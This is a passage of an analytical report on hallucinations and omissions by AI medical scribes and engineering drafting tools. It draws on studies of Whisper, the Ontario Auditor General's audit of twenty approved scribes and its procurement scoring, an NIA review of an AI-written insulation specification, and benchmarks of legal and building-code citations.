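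Evidence from real speech links hallucinations to pauses, though fairly weakly. In the Koenecke study, recordings from speakers with aphasia contained no voice for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for the control group. Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. Within each group, however, segments with hallucinations had only slightly more silence than those without (42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia). Pauses raise the risk but are a poor guide to which passage of a transcript is false. They are common in consultations, for example while the doctor examines the patient or reads a test result.

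Some tests use recordings with no speech, so any text in the transcript must be invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88% for the same model on a different set of recordings. Neither figure is an error rate for medical consultations, which are mostly speech.

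### Fixes since 2023, and other recognisers

Whisper improved while Koenecke and colleagues were still studying it. They re-ran the 187 problem segments in December 2023, after an update the previous month, and only 12 still produced hallucinations. In a random sample of 250 segments, they found one new case.

Other researchers have since reduced the problem further in experiments. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports more than 80% fewer hallucinations on non-speech audio with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activations and cut the hallucination rate from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) takes a simpler approach, listing the phrases Whisper most often invents so that software can delete them. Such a filter can remove "Thank you for watching!"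 but not an invented sentence that would fit a consultation.

These fixes help only if the product used in the clinic includes them. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Whisper is still widely used and still produces sentences from audio that contains no speech. The paper also warns that the defect can spread to other recognisers trained on Whisper's transcripts, such as Distil-Whisper. However, *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than the original on long recordings.

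Koenecke and colleagues believed in early 2024 that the problem was specific to OpenAI. They had tried the 187 segments on speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI and found no comparable hallucinations. The comparison was lopsided because they had chosen segments on which Whisper failed, and the rival services might have failed on others. Later evidence suggests the problem is not limited to OpenAI. In *HALAS* (2026), human annotators found hallucinations in the output of all seven modern recognisers tested on recordings of company earnings calls. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested other recent systems, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, on files of noise, and they wrote text for at least a quarter of the files. A hospital therefore can't rule out invented sentences just by choosing a scribe that doesn't use Whisper.

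### Errors in writing the note

Even with a perfect transcript, the language model that writes the note can add or lose facts. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured how often this happens. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultation transcripts each, most of them from mock primary care appointments. Nearly all of the experiments used GPT-4-32k-0613, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to write the notes. The researchers changed the prompt or procedure between experiments. The 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences.

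Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two assigned to each. They marked a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and they looked for relevant facts in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%) and rated 84 of these (44%) as major. Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications, such as an urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had mentioned. Another 30% denied something that came up in the consultation. For example, one note reported no other significant symptoms, although the patient had described tiredness and feeling hot. The rest mixed up separate topics or gave a cause that the doctor had not stated.

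Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that tells colleagues and the patient what to do next. Asgari and colleagues report 21% for the plan, 10.5% for the assessment and 5.2% for symptoms. These are most likely percentages of all 191 hallucinations, which would put about 40 of the 84 major ones in the plan. A reviewer short of time should therefore start with the plan, even though it comes at the end.

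The notes also left out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and the doctors rated 286 of these omissions (17%) as major. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more frequent that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Omissions are also harder to notice, because the reviewer has to remember what the note doesn't mention.

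The prompt and procedure made a large difference. The table gives the published counts for five of the experiments, each with 25 notes.

| Set-up | Major hallucinations | All hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt (experiment 3) | 4 | 9 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with detailed style rules (8) | 1 | not stated | 10 | 74 |
| List of facts extracted first (5) | 25 | 54 | 47 | 188 |
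| Fixed data format, first version (6) | not stated | 4 | 61 | 130 |
| Fixed data format, final version (11) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 54 |

The prompt in experiment 3 included a warning that every decision was "life or death" and had to be completely accurate. Experiment 8 replaced that warning with more practical instructions, such as listing each medicine with its dose, frequency and purpose, and writing "unknown" when the transcript didn't give a problem's status. Major hallucinations fell from four to one, which the paper reports as a 75% reduction. A difference of three errors could easily be chance, but the drop in omissions is more convincing.

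In experiment 5, the model first broke the transcript down into separate facts and then wrote the note from those. This produced six times as many hallucinations as experiment 3, perhaps because the facts lost the context that connected them. A clinic can't assume that its scribe's error rate will stay the same after it changes the template or receives an update from the supplier.

This is also a reason not to treat 1.47% as the error rate of AI scribes in general. It is an average over good and bad set-ups, and it includes one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves. Those notes had slightly more major hallucinations than those from experiment 8, and fewer omissions, so notes written without AI also contain unsupported statements. The study judged every sentence against the transcript, so a drug name the recogniser had already got wrong would have counted as correct. All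 the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company that makes a scribe. They published results that were bad for their own designs, but an independent repeat with newer models would be more useful than another improvement to the prompt.

### From sentences to whole notes

As with the citations in a specification, a low error rate per sentence adds up over a whole note. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being a hallucination, it has a 98.53% chance of not being one. For a note of 30 sentences, about the average length in the study, and with errors independent of one another, the calculation is:

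chance of at least one hallucination = 1 − 0.9853³⁰ ≈ 0.36

Roughly one note in three would contain a hallucination. By the same calculation, about 18% of notes would contain a major hallucination, since these made up 0.65% of sentences.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. If a model misunderstands why a patient takes a drug, the mistake can appear in the history, the assessment and the plan. Some set-ups are also much worse than others. Experiment 5 had 54 of the 191 hallucinations in only 25 notes. The other 137 can have affected at most 137 notes, so no more than 162 of the 450 notes, or 36%, contained a hallucination.

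Clustering therefore means that errors appear in fewer notes, with more in each. A reviewer who finds one unsupported sentence should read the rest of that note with more suspicion.

### Mishearings and inventions in medication lists

Reports from clinics also describe errors in which the software wrongly transcribes a word that somebody did say. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes an AI scribe used in the cardiology department of OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam. The scribe changed pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, to "plantenzorg", the Dutch for "plant care". It changed nebivolol, a drug for high blood pressure, to a statement that the patient was having no fun ("geen lol").

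The misheard words sound like the drug names, so these errors have a source in the recording. Burke and Schellmann describe "hyperactivated antibiotics" as an addition. A doctor can correct a mishearing by replaying the audio, but will find no words there that correspond to an invention. Both checks need the recording, which the OLVG system deletes after a week.

A register lookup can also miss mishearings. "Plantenzorg" is an ordinary word, so software that checks only the entries it recognises as drugs may skip it. The note then contains a nonsensical phrase and omits a medicine the patient takes. The nebivolol sentence is worse in one respect, because it reads like a plausible patient complaint.

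At least one of the OLVG scribe's errors looks more like an invention. After a patient talked about past cancer treatment, the draft advised continuing chemotherapy, which is not a cardiologist's decision. Meijer and de Jong concluded that doctors must read every line before signing. They also note that a scribe with access to the chart can match a spoken "diuretic" to the furosemide on the medication list. Their report gives examples but no error counts, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

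*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian simulation in which ten pharmacists acted out interviews about patients' medicines while smart glasses recorded them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in a structured medication history from each video, including what it could read on the packaging. Pharmacists then checked 2,160 data points from 100 interviews.

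The scribe got 46 of these wrong (2%). In 36 cases it entered incorrect information, and in ten it marked something as missing that was in the recording. Eight of the incorrect entries were medication names, out of 372 medicines. In three of them the scribe misidentified lercanidipine, a blood pressure drug, and the other five involved products that combine two drugs. In one example, it changed dutasteride/tamsulosin to solifenacin/tamsulosin. Solifenacin is a real drug for an overactive bladder, so a register lookup would not catch this misapplied name. Outside the names, the scribe clearly invented a detail when it recorded that a patient took a medicine for pain, although nobody had mentioned it.

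Accuracy dropped to 81% when the model had only audio. Most of the additional errors were omissions, which rose from 10 to 358. Incorrect entries rose from 36 to 52, but this increase was not statistically significant. So when the model couldn't see a label, it mostly reported that the information was missing. That is safer than what happened in the handwritten prescription test described earlier, where models filled in up to 21% of the blank fields. The comparison with video somewhat exaggerates the weakness of audio-only scribes, because the researchers had refined their instructions only on video, and nobody had to read a label aloud.

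The 98% accuracy with video is probably higher than a real clinic would achieve, because the pharmacists worked with good lighting, new labels and mostly common medicines. Even so, accuracy on medication names ranged from 89% to 100% depending on the interviewing pharmacist, which is further evidence that errors cluster.

### What staff notice

In 2024, Gold Coast Hospital and Health Service in Australia gave an AI scribe to 100 outpatient clinicians for 16 weeks. Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, did not measure an error rate, but they report that 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including medicines, drug allergies and blood pressure readings that had not come up in the consultation. Only 43 clinicians replied, so 47% is about 20 people, and about four of them said that hallucinations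 were frequent.

The 47% is the share of respondents who noticed at least one hallucination during the trial, not the share of notes that contained one. The clinicians each used the scribe for an average of 75 consultations. If only 1% of notes had a hallucination that a doctor would notice, a clinician with 75 notes would have about a 53% chance of seeing at least one. The survey is therefore compatible with doctors noticing hallucinations in only a small share of notes.

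This evidence is much less informative about errors that nobody noticed. The doctors in the Asgari study were looking for unsupported sentences and had the transcript, whereas a clinician at the end of an appointment relies on memory. One Gold Coast doctor described reading a long passage in a draft and not knowing whether the events in it had happened, which left the doctor to trust the scribe.

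Memon and colleagues also had a senior clinician score 18 AI notes and the doctors' own notes of the same appointments, using transcripts that the scribe itself had made. The AI notes averaged 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination. They scored slightly lower than the doctors' notes on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83), but higher on thoroughness and organisation. Eighteen notes are too few to reveal an error that occurs once in 50. The trial also covered only one product, so unlike Ontario's test of twenty scribes, it can't show how scribes differ.

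## Ontario's test of twenty AI scribes

The Canadian province of Ontario keeps a list of approved AI scribes that doctors and other health professionals can buy at a discount. Supply Ontario, the government's purchasing agency, chose the products in consultation with the Ministry of Health, Ontario Health (which coordinates the province's health services) and OntarioMD (a subsidiary of the Ontario Medical Association that advises doctors on technology). The first 20 vendors joined the list in April 2025. During the selection, each vendor's scribe had written clinical notes from the same two recorded consultations, and all 20 had made mistakes.

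The mistakes became public on 12 May 2026, in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*. Auditor General Shelley Spence and her staff reviewed comments by the evaluators, medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health who had assessed the notes for Supply Ontario. The auditors did not test any scribes themselves.

### What the scribes got wrong

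The recordings were simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. Each vendor ran them through its scribe and sent in the notes.

| Error in the notes | Vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Fabricated information or treatment suggestions | 9 |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one of the two tests | 17 |
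| Missed such details in both tests | 6 |

The last two rows overlap. Eleven vendors missed mental-health details in one test and six in both, so 23 of the 40 notes lacked something important about the patient's mental health. Some summaries count only the six vendors that missed details in both tests. For example, the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), an account of a meeting at which Spence presented the audit, puts omissions at 30%. Omissions were the most common problem, but that figure makes them look like the least common.

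Some scribes added a therapy referral or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Others recorded that the patient had anxiety, or that there were "no masses found", although neither subject came up in the recordings. The statement about masses is especially worrying because a later reader would assume somebody had checked the patient for lumps. The invented referrals and tests would normally appear in the plan, the part of the note where the Asgari study found the most major hallucinations.

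The auditors don't name the prescribed drug or the drugs that the scribes recorded instead, so readers can't tell whether any of the recorded drugs were nonexistent. The phrase "a different drug" suggests real medicines, though an evaluator might also have described a garbled name that way. If the drugs were real, the errors were misapplied identifiers, and a register lookup would not have caught them. The audit is good evidence that scribes can record the wrong medicine, but it does not show that they invent drug names.

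### What two consultations can establish

Two consultations are enough to show that a scribe can make a certain error, but they say very little about how often it does. Suppose a scribe gets the drug wrong in a share p of its notes, and that errors in different notes are independent. Then:

chance of two correct notes = (1 − p)²

A scribe that gets the drug wrong in 78% of its notes has about a 5% chance of getting it right twice in a row. So by the usual 95% standard, a scribe that got the drug right both times could still be wrong in three quarters of its notes. A scribe that is wrong in only 2.5% of notes also has about a 5% chance of at least one error in two attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a scribe gets the drug wrong in fewer than 5% of consultations, an evaluator would need 59 consultations in a row without an error.

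The 20 vendors' results provide less evidence than 20 independent tests would, because they all used the same recordings. If the doctor in one recording mumbled a drug name, or the name sounded like another, the 12 scribes that made errors may all have failed on the same word. Some vendors may also use the same speech recogniser or language model. The auditors don't say how many drugs the recordings mentioned or how clear the audio was, so the result doesn't mean that a scribe has a 60% chance of getting a prescription wrong.

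The auditors also don't give results for individual vendors. A doctor choosing from the list can't tell which eight scribes recorded the right drug.

### How the vendors passed

Supply Ontario selected the vendors in two stages. First, vendors declared that their products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and generating comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 points.

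| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Business, such as training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
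| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

Accuracy counted for 4% of the score, as the press reported. The clinical format score also reflected whether vendors monitored and improved the accuracy of their notes, but only the 20 accuracy points depended on what the scribes wrote about the two consultations.

A vendor needed 371 of 530 points to pass, with no minimum for any single criterion. It could score zero for accuracy, lose another 139 points elsewhere and still pass. The average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 for accuracy, and would have passed without those 12. A presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, so a vendor without one would have needed full marks for everything else.

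The vendors also generated their notes with no evaluator watching. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result, or corrected a note by hand. The auditors raise this as a risk but don't report that any vendor did it. If some did, the counts overstate their scribes' accuracy. Live demonstrations are practical even for a large programme. Canada Health Infoway used them to choose vendors for a national programme that offered scribe licences to up to 10,000 clinicians, according to the C.D. Howe Institute.

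Supply Ontario also took the vendors' word on security. Eleven of the 20 vendors provided no independent security report or certificate, although Supply Ontario's public web page for the list, *Tender-20123*, says vendors had to provide at least one recognised certification. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn*, the family doctors and researchers Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff argue that this reliance on unverified claims is a more important finding than the hallucinations. They have a point, since better models might make fewer errors but would not improve how the agency checks vendors' claims.

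Giancola and Vescera later reported, in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news website*, that one approved vendor's site carried testimonials from two doctors whom they could not find on any Canadian medical register. The company did not answer their questions. The testimonials are another reason to check vendors' claims, though they don't show whether the company's AI scribe writes good notes.

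Doctors had reason to think the list offered more assurance than this. OntarioMD tells clinicians that the listed vendors meet the province's privacy and security standards. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025), OntarioMD's chief medical officer called the list "a curated selection". She said doctors had helped develop every criterion, including documentation accuracy, but did not mention how few points accuracy was worth.

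### The recommendations and Supply Ontario's replies

Three of the Auditor General of Ontario's recommendations would make it harder for an inaccurate scribe to win approval or for an unchecked note to enter a patient's record. In Recommendation 5, the Auditor General asks Supply Ontario to give accuracy, bias, security and privacy more weight in future AI purchases, and to set minimum scores for them. The agency refused to change the weights, replying that the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave these matters appropriate weight. This argument is weak for accuracy because vendors passed the mandatory stage on their own declarations, so only the 20 points depended on an evaluator reading the notes.

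Supply Ontario did agree to minimum scores, which may well be more useful than higher weights. Even if accuracy has more weight, a vendor can offset a low accuracy score with points from other criteria, but it can't offset a missed minimum. But in its reply, the agency describes the minimums as a way to emphasise security and privacy controls, and does not mention accuracy.

Recommendation 6 was that Supply Ontario adopt good practice from other places and require vendors to build in a mandatory attestation, in which doctors confirm that they have checked the notes. OntarioMD's guidelines already told doctors to check them, but approved scribes did not have to include an attestation. Supply Ontario agreed with the recommendation and promised to implement best practices from guidelines by Ontario's privacy commissioner. However, it promised only to work with vendors on whether mandatory attestation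 is feasible in future purchases. Adding this step looks technically simple, since approved scribes must already let clinicians review and edit notes on screen.

Recommendation 9 would make live demonstrations mandatory in future AI purchases. Supply Ontario agreed with this as well, but said only that it would "consider" using them.

### Were the scribes out of date?

Will Falk, a health-care consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology that it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated (*Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026). Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe in Alberta, similarly told Glauser that earlier models were much less accurate than current ones (*AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, 2026).

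The auditors don't date the test. Li and Canadian Healthcare Technology place it in 2024, and it must have happened by April 2025, when the list took effect. Most of the products have probably changed considerably since then, so the counts probably don't describe scribes on sale in October 2026. But nobody appears to have published a repeat with current versions, and Falk himself said that scribes probably still hallucinate. The Australian medication interviews described earlier, which used a newer model, also produced some wrong drug names.

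The software's age also doesn't excuse the selection process, because the same rules could have approved an inaccurate scribe in any year. In January 2026, Supply Ontario (2026) invited applications from new vendors but excluded those already on the list. The original 20 therefore did not have to have their newer versions tested.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, raised a different objection, that the scribes in the test were "not actually in operational use with doctors" (quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). That is true of the test, and the auditors don't report any errors in real patients' records. But the test was meant to decide which products would go on the list doctors could buy from, and all 20 did.

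A spokesperson for the health minister told Giancola and Vescera that about 5,000 physicians in the province were using an AI scribe and that there were no known reports of patient harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because a wrong drug in a note may not do harm until months later, when another doctor relies on it.

### Does the doctor's review answer the audit?

The most common reply to the audit is that doctors are responsible for checking the notes. In *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments 'hallucinated' in testing*, Crawford told CP24 that doctors make the final decisions on prescriptions. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compared a scribe's draft to a medical student's notes, which a doctor would also review and correct.

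These critics are right that the test measured errors in drafts, not in signed notes, and doctors do catch some of those errors. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser that his scribe once wrote that a patient from Iran was from Iraq, and once that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week did not drink. He corrected both immediately. Ogunyemi has heard of doctors who spell out the names of medicines, or say both the brand and generic names, so that the scribe is less likely to mishear them. That seems a sensible precaution against the drug error that 12 of the scribes made, though nobody in the article reports how well it works.

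Neither the auditors nor their critics measured how many errors doctors miss. The most common fault in the Ontario test was leaving out mental-health details. This was also among the hardest faults to notice, because a doctor has to remember the details to see that the draft omits them.

If the safety of scribes depends on doctors reading every note, there is a good case for software that prompts them to confirm they have done so. Supply Ontario required scribes to let doctors review notes but did not require a record that they had. The argument about review therefore supports Recommendation 6 more than it undermines the audit. An attestation would not prove that a doctor had read the note carefully, but it would stop drafts from entering the medical record unconfirmed.

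### Action since May 2026

The Ontario government says it has acted on some of the audit's recommendations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. The clearest change for scribes is in security, where Supply Ontario says all current contracts now require an independent report every year. There is no public sign so far of a new accuracy test or a mandatory attestation. In July 2026, Supply Ontario's page listed 29 vendors and still stated that clinicians must be able to review and edit notes, but it did not mention having to confirm that they had done so. In June, France Gélinas, the opposition's health critic, had called for the government to restart the process and make every vendor reapply.

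The province has taken a different approach to a larger purchase, a province-wide medical record system for primary care, which it opened to bidding in July. Santis Health's *Rapid Recap* (2026), a consultancy's reading of the bidding documents, reports that vendors must disclose every AI function and meet requirements for accuracy, bias, reliability and safety. The province can also veto any AI function, and local companies get no advantage in the scoring. However, the province has not yet defined the accuracy requirements. They apply to AI functions in the new record systems, and Santis Health does not report any change to the rules for scribes already on the list.

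The Auditor General's office checks progress on its recommendations after two years and again after five. The first check is therefore due around May 2028, shortly after the scribe list's initial three-year term ends on 27 April. Supply Ontario can extend the list for one more year.

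## An AI-written insulation specification and other engineering drafts

Ontario's evaluators could compare each scribe's note with a recording of the consultation. An engineering specification, which tells a contractor what to buy and install, has no such recording, so the reviewer has to compare it with the published standards and the conditions in the building. The National Insulation Association (NIA), an American trade body, has published an example of such a review for chilled-water pipes.

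NIA's *Bad Specs* begins with a prompt asking an AI tool for an insulation specification for chilled water at 44°F (about 7°C) in a conditioned interior space. The specification was to cover the material, the ASTM standards, the thickness, the vapour retarder (a layer that slows water vapour) and the jacket around the insulation. Members of NIA's Technical Information Committee then criticised the result. This was a demonstration, and nobody built anything from the draft. The article doesn't name the tool. It prints a condensed version of the answer, so the full text may have contained some details that the reviewers found missing.

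Insulation on a cold pipe has to prevent condensation as well as save energy. Water vapour in the room moves towards the cold metal and condenses on it. The water can soak the insulation, making it less effective, and corrode the pipe.

### The draft, line by line

The draft first specifies flexible elastomeric foam "per ASTM C534-19". That standard covers the material as both tubes and sheets, and the draft doesn't say which to use. The reviewers wanted it to require the tubular type for pipes. As written, a contractor could wrap the pipes in sheets and still claim to have followed the specification, probably with more glued seams that can leak vapour. Finding this omission required knowing what the standard contains. In their correction, the reviewers call the tubular form Type II, but manufacturers usually label it Type I, so an engineer should take the type number from the standard and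 not from the article.

The next line sets the thickness at one inch for all pipes up to four inches. The draft gives no source for this, so it is an unsupported value and not a false citation. The reviewers point to ASHRAE 90.1, an American energy standard for buildings, and warn that it may require considerably more insulation to prevent condensation. That runs two questions together. An energy standard sets a minimum thickness to limit wasted energy, while condensation depends mainly on how humid the air is. The outside of the insulation stays dry if it is warmer than the dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense:

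surface temperature = room temperature − (room temperature − pipe temperature) × s

Here s is the share of the total thermal resistance that comes from the thin layer of still air at the surface. Suppose s is 0.15 for one inch of foam. In a room at 75°F and 50% humidity, the surface is at about 70°F and the dew point is 55°F, so the pipe stays dry. In a plant room at 85°F and 90% humidity, the surface is at about 79°F and the dew point is 82°F, so water drips from the pipe.

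One inch may therefore be enough in the conditioned space that the prompt described. But the draft applies it to every pipe size without a calculation, and the contractor may run the same pipe through a humid room or start the chilled water before the air conditioning works. The problem came to light through practical knowledge that the right thickness varies with pipe size, temperature and climate. NIA warns that specifying a single thickness can pass the review of a contractor's proposed products and still violate the building code.

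The third line, which calls for a factory-applied vapour retarder "per ASTM C921", contains the clearest error. According to the reviewers, C921 covers the properties of jacketing materials, not the performance of vapour retarders on elastomeric foam, so it is a misapplied identifier. A product could meet C921 and still give the pipe too little protection from moisture. A register lookup would confirm that C921 exists but would not reveal the error, which the reviewers caught because they knew what the standard is for.

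The last line asks for an "SSL" jacket, again to C921. SSL usually stands for self-sealing lap, the adhesive flap that closes a jacket. This time the standard does concern jackets, but the draft sets no limit on permeance, which measures how easily water vapour passes through a material. The reviewers give 0.02 perms (the American unit) as a typical maximum for cold pipes. Without a limit, an engineer has no grounds to reject an overly permeable jacket before the contractor installs it, and an inspector has no figure to check it against. This is another omission, and perhaps the hardest of the four faults to notice, because the line names a product and a standard and so looks complete to anyone who doesn't know it needs a permeance limit.

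None of the four lines contains an invented identifier. NIA warns that AI tools make up association guidelines, but it gives no example. It also concedes that engineers have long copied old specifications without understanding them, but points out that a section from a 1999 project at least worked on that project.

### Invented references in other professional documents

Public examples of real engineering documents that cite nonexistent standards are hard to find. Most well-documented AI fabrications come from court cases, and some resemble what an engineer might encounter.

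The nearest parallel to an invented clause is an English insolvency case, Cork v Smith. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) describes how a junior solicitor at Pinsent Masons used AI to research a point of law, and the AI produced false text for Insolvency Rule 12.37(5). Courts almost always decide this kind of application without a hearing, but the judge ordered one because two of the firm's letters contained misleading statements.

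According to Texas Lawbook, an American expert witness on government standards and practices used ChatGPT to draft parts of a report, and the opposing side found that it contained invented quotations from the manuals of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. The manuals were real, so checking that they existed would not have exposed the false quotations.

Other experts have cited articles that do not exist. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert for this reason in August 2026. In *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*, Mosby (2026) describes how an expert on AI and misinformation was excluded after citing two fake articles in a declaration. Mosby advises experts not to assume that knowing their subject will let them spot errors "by eye".

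Construction disputes offer less evidence. In Wang v Moutidis, an Australian case about a leaking house, a builder without a lawyer submitted closing arguments written by AI. Mondaq's *Understanding contractual obligations* reports that the judge found "obvious errors or irrelevancies" in them, but it doesn't mention an invented standard.

Engineers in Britain can also report safety problems confidentially to CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures). It publishes the reports without names so that others can learn from them, as its head of operations explains in *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025). In April 2026, CROSS (2026) published a report from a user of structural analysis software who had noticed incorrect properties for a steel section. This is the same kind of error as a false value beside a correct standard number, though CROSS doesn't attribute it to AI.

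Courts produce many more examples because each side in a lawsuit has a motive to check the other's citations, and judges publish what they find. RICS Land Journal cites a tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee that had recorded more than 66 confirmed or suspected cases of AI-invented citations. Outsiders also check published reports. The company GPTZero found that only five of 45 citations in a KPMG report on AI were accurate, according to the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026).

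Few cases of invented standards in engineering drafts are public, but this is weak evidence that the errors are rare. A draft usually stays between the designer, the client and the contractor. A reviewer who finds a nonexistent clause deletes it, and a contractor asks the designer for a correction. Neither has much reason to record that a model wrote it, and the designer has some reason not to. Many standards are also behind a paywall, so outsiders can't easily check a citation. A wrong clause number may cause no visible trouble for years if the part it refers to is sound. Construction Owners' *AI hallucinations risk construction decisions* warns that one incorrect AI label can turn up months later in a safety log or a claim file.

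### Clauses and rules from memory

Experiments give a better idea of how often models get such references wrong, although the best count of invented clauses comes from law. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models questions about Thai law and checked every section they cited against a collection of the statutes. A citation counted as hallucinated if the law didn't exist or had no such section. The researchers left out citations they couldn't confirm or rule out using the collection.

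The 13 proprietary models invented no sections of law, or almost none, when they answered from memory. In a group of Thai models with 8 billion parameters, between 2.0% and 23.8% of the cited sections did not exist. The rate was 19.4% for OpenThai 2.0 Legal, a model made for legal work. Of the 19,815 false citations, 3,606 named a real law but a section it doesn't have. The rest named laws that don't exist, and most of those came from two small Nemotron models.

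These results suggest that an office using a leading model has less reason to worry about invented clause numbers than one running a small model on its own computers. Technical standards may be harder to cite correctly than statutes, because laws are free to read online, while a model may have seen only fragments of a standard that its publisher sells. The count also covers only whether a cited section exists, so a citation like the insulation draft's C921 would have passed.

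*AECBench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 4,800 questions about architecture, engineering and construction in China. Engineers wrote most of the questions, and more senior engineers reviewed them. In one task, the model reads an exact excerpt from a building code and picks which of four codes it comes from. Scores ranged from 64% for GPT o3-mini to 87% for DeepSeek-R1, with an average of 74%. But every model scored at least 95% on matching technical terms to their definitions. Because the models are much better at the field's vocabulary than at identifying which code contains a rule, their drafts can easily sound right while citing the wrong code.

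*Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 more recent models on 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions about Hong Kong's fire code, without supplying the code. GPT-5 helped write the questions, and two architects and a fire engineer checked them. One question is whether a restaurant with 80 customers can have a main exit door that opens inwards. It can't, because doors that serve more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape.

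| Model | Multiple choice | Open questions: accuracy | Open questions: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 89% | 64 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 66 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 58 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 57 | 67 |

The highest multiple-choice score was 90%, from Grok-4, which may have searched the web. Architects and fire engineers then rated the open answers of a few of the models without knowing which model had written each one. These ratings were much lower than the multiple-choice scores, perhaps because a model can pick out a rule from four options that it can't state unaided. Every model scored higher for clarity than for accuracy, so clear writing was little evidence that the rule was right.

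For accuracy, an expert gave 100 to a fully accurate answer, 60 to one that left out critical information, 30 to one with fabricated content and 0 to one that misunderstood the rule, so the ratings are not percentages of correct answers. An answer that cited a real but irrelevant clause still got 80. That seems generous, because a contractor who follows the wrong clause is misled as badly as one who looks for a clause that doesn't exist. Qiu and colleagues also dropped 32 of the 100 open questions because the experts disagreed strongly about the answers. Some of that disagreement may come from the code itself, which even the Buildings Department can interpret in different ways.

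In a second round of multiple-choice questions, the prompt no longer mentioned Hong Kong or its code. Accuracy fell in 12 of 14 set-ups, and Grok-4's fell from 90% to 84%. An engineer should therefore name the country and the code in the prompt, although the insulation example shows that naming the right family of standards is not enough.

### Single answers and whole reports

Most engineering drafts are long, and models seem to misstate facts in them that they give correctly when asked directly. Liang and colleagues describe a model that wrote a structural report for a building in the Jiang'an District of Wuhan and gave the district's official earthquake intensity as 7 degrees. When they asked for the intensity by itself, the model correctly gave 6 degrees. Using 7 would probably make this building stronger than necessary, but understating the intensity by the same amount would make a building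 too weak.

The models scored low on complete reports, getting between 16 and 44 out of 100 for a report that sets out the basis of a structural design. DeepSeek-R1 marked these reports, including its own, against criteria written by experts. The scores may be too high for the worst reports, because in a separate comparison, models gave an average of 4.25 points to documents that human experts had rated between 0 and 2.

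Models also did poorly at checking designs. In another task, they had to decide whether a design broke the code and pick the reason from four options. DeepSeek-R1 again scored highest, at 52%. A second model of that generation therefore probably can't be relied on to review the first one's draft.

The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) advises its members to ask AI for one small step at a time, such as the shear capacity of a column, rather than the whole design of an element. The Wuhan example supports this advice. IStructE also recommends asking for section, clause and equation numbers, which make a calculation easier to check, but only if somebody looks them up in the standard.

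### Values in tables

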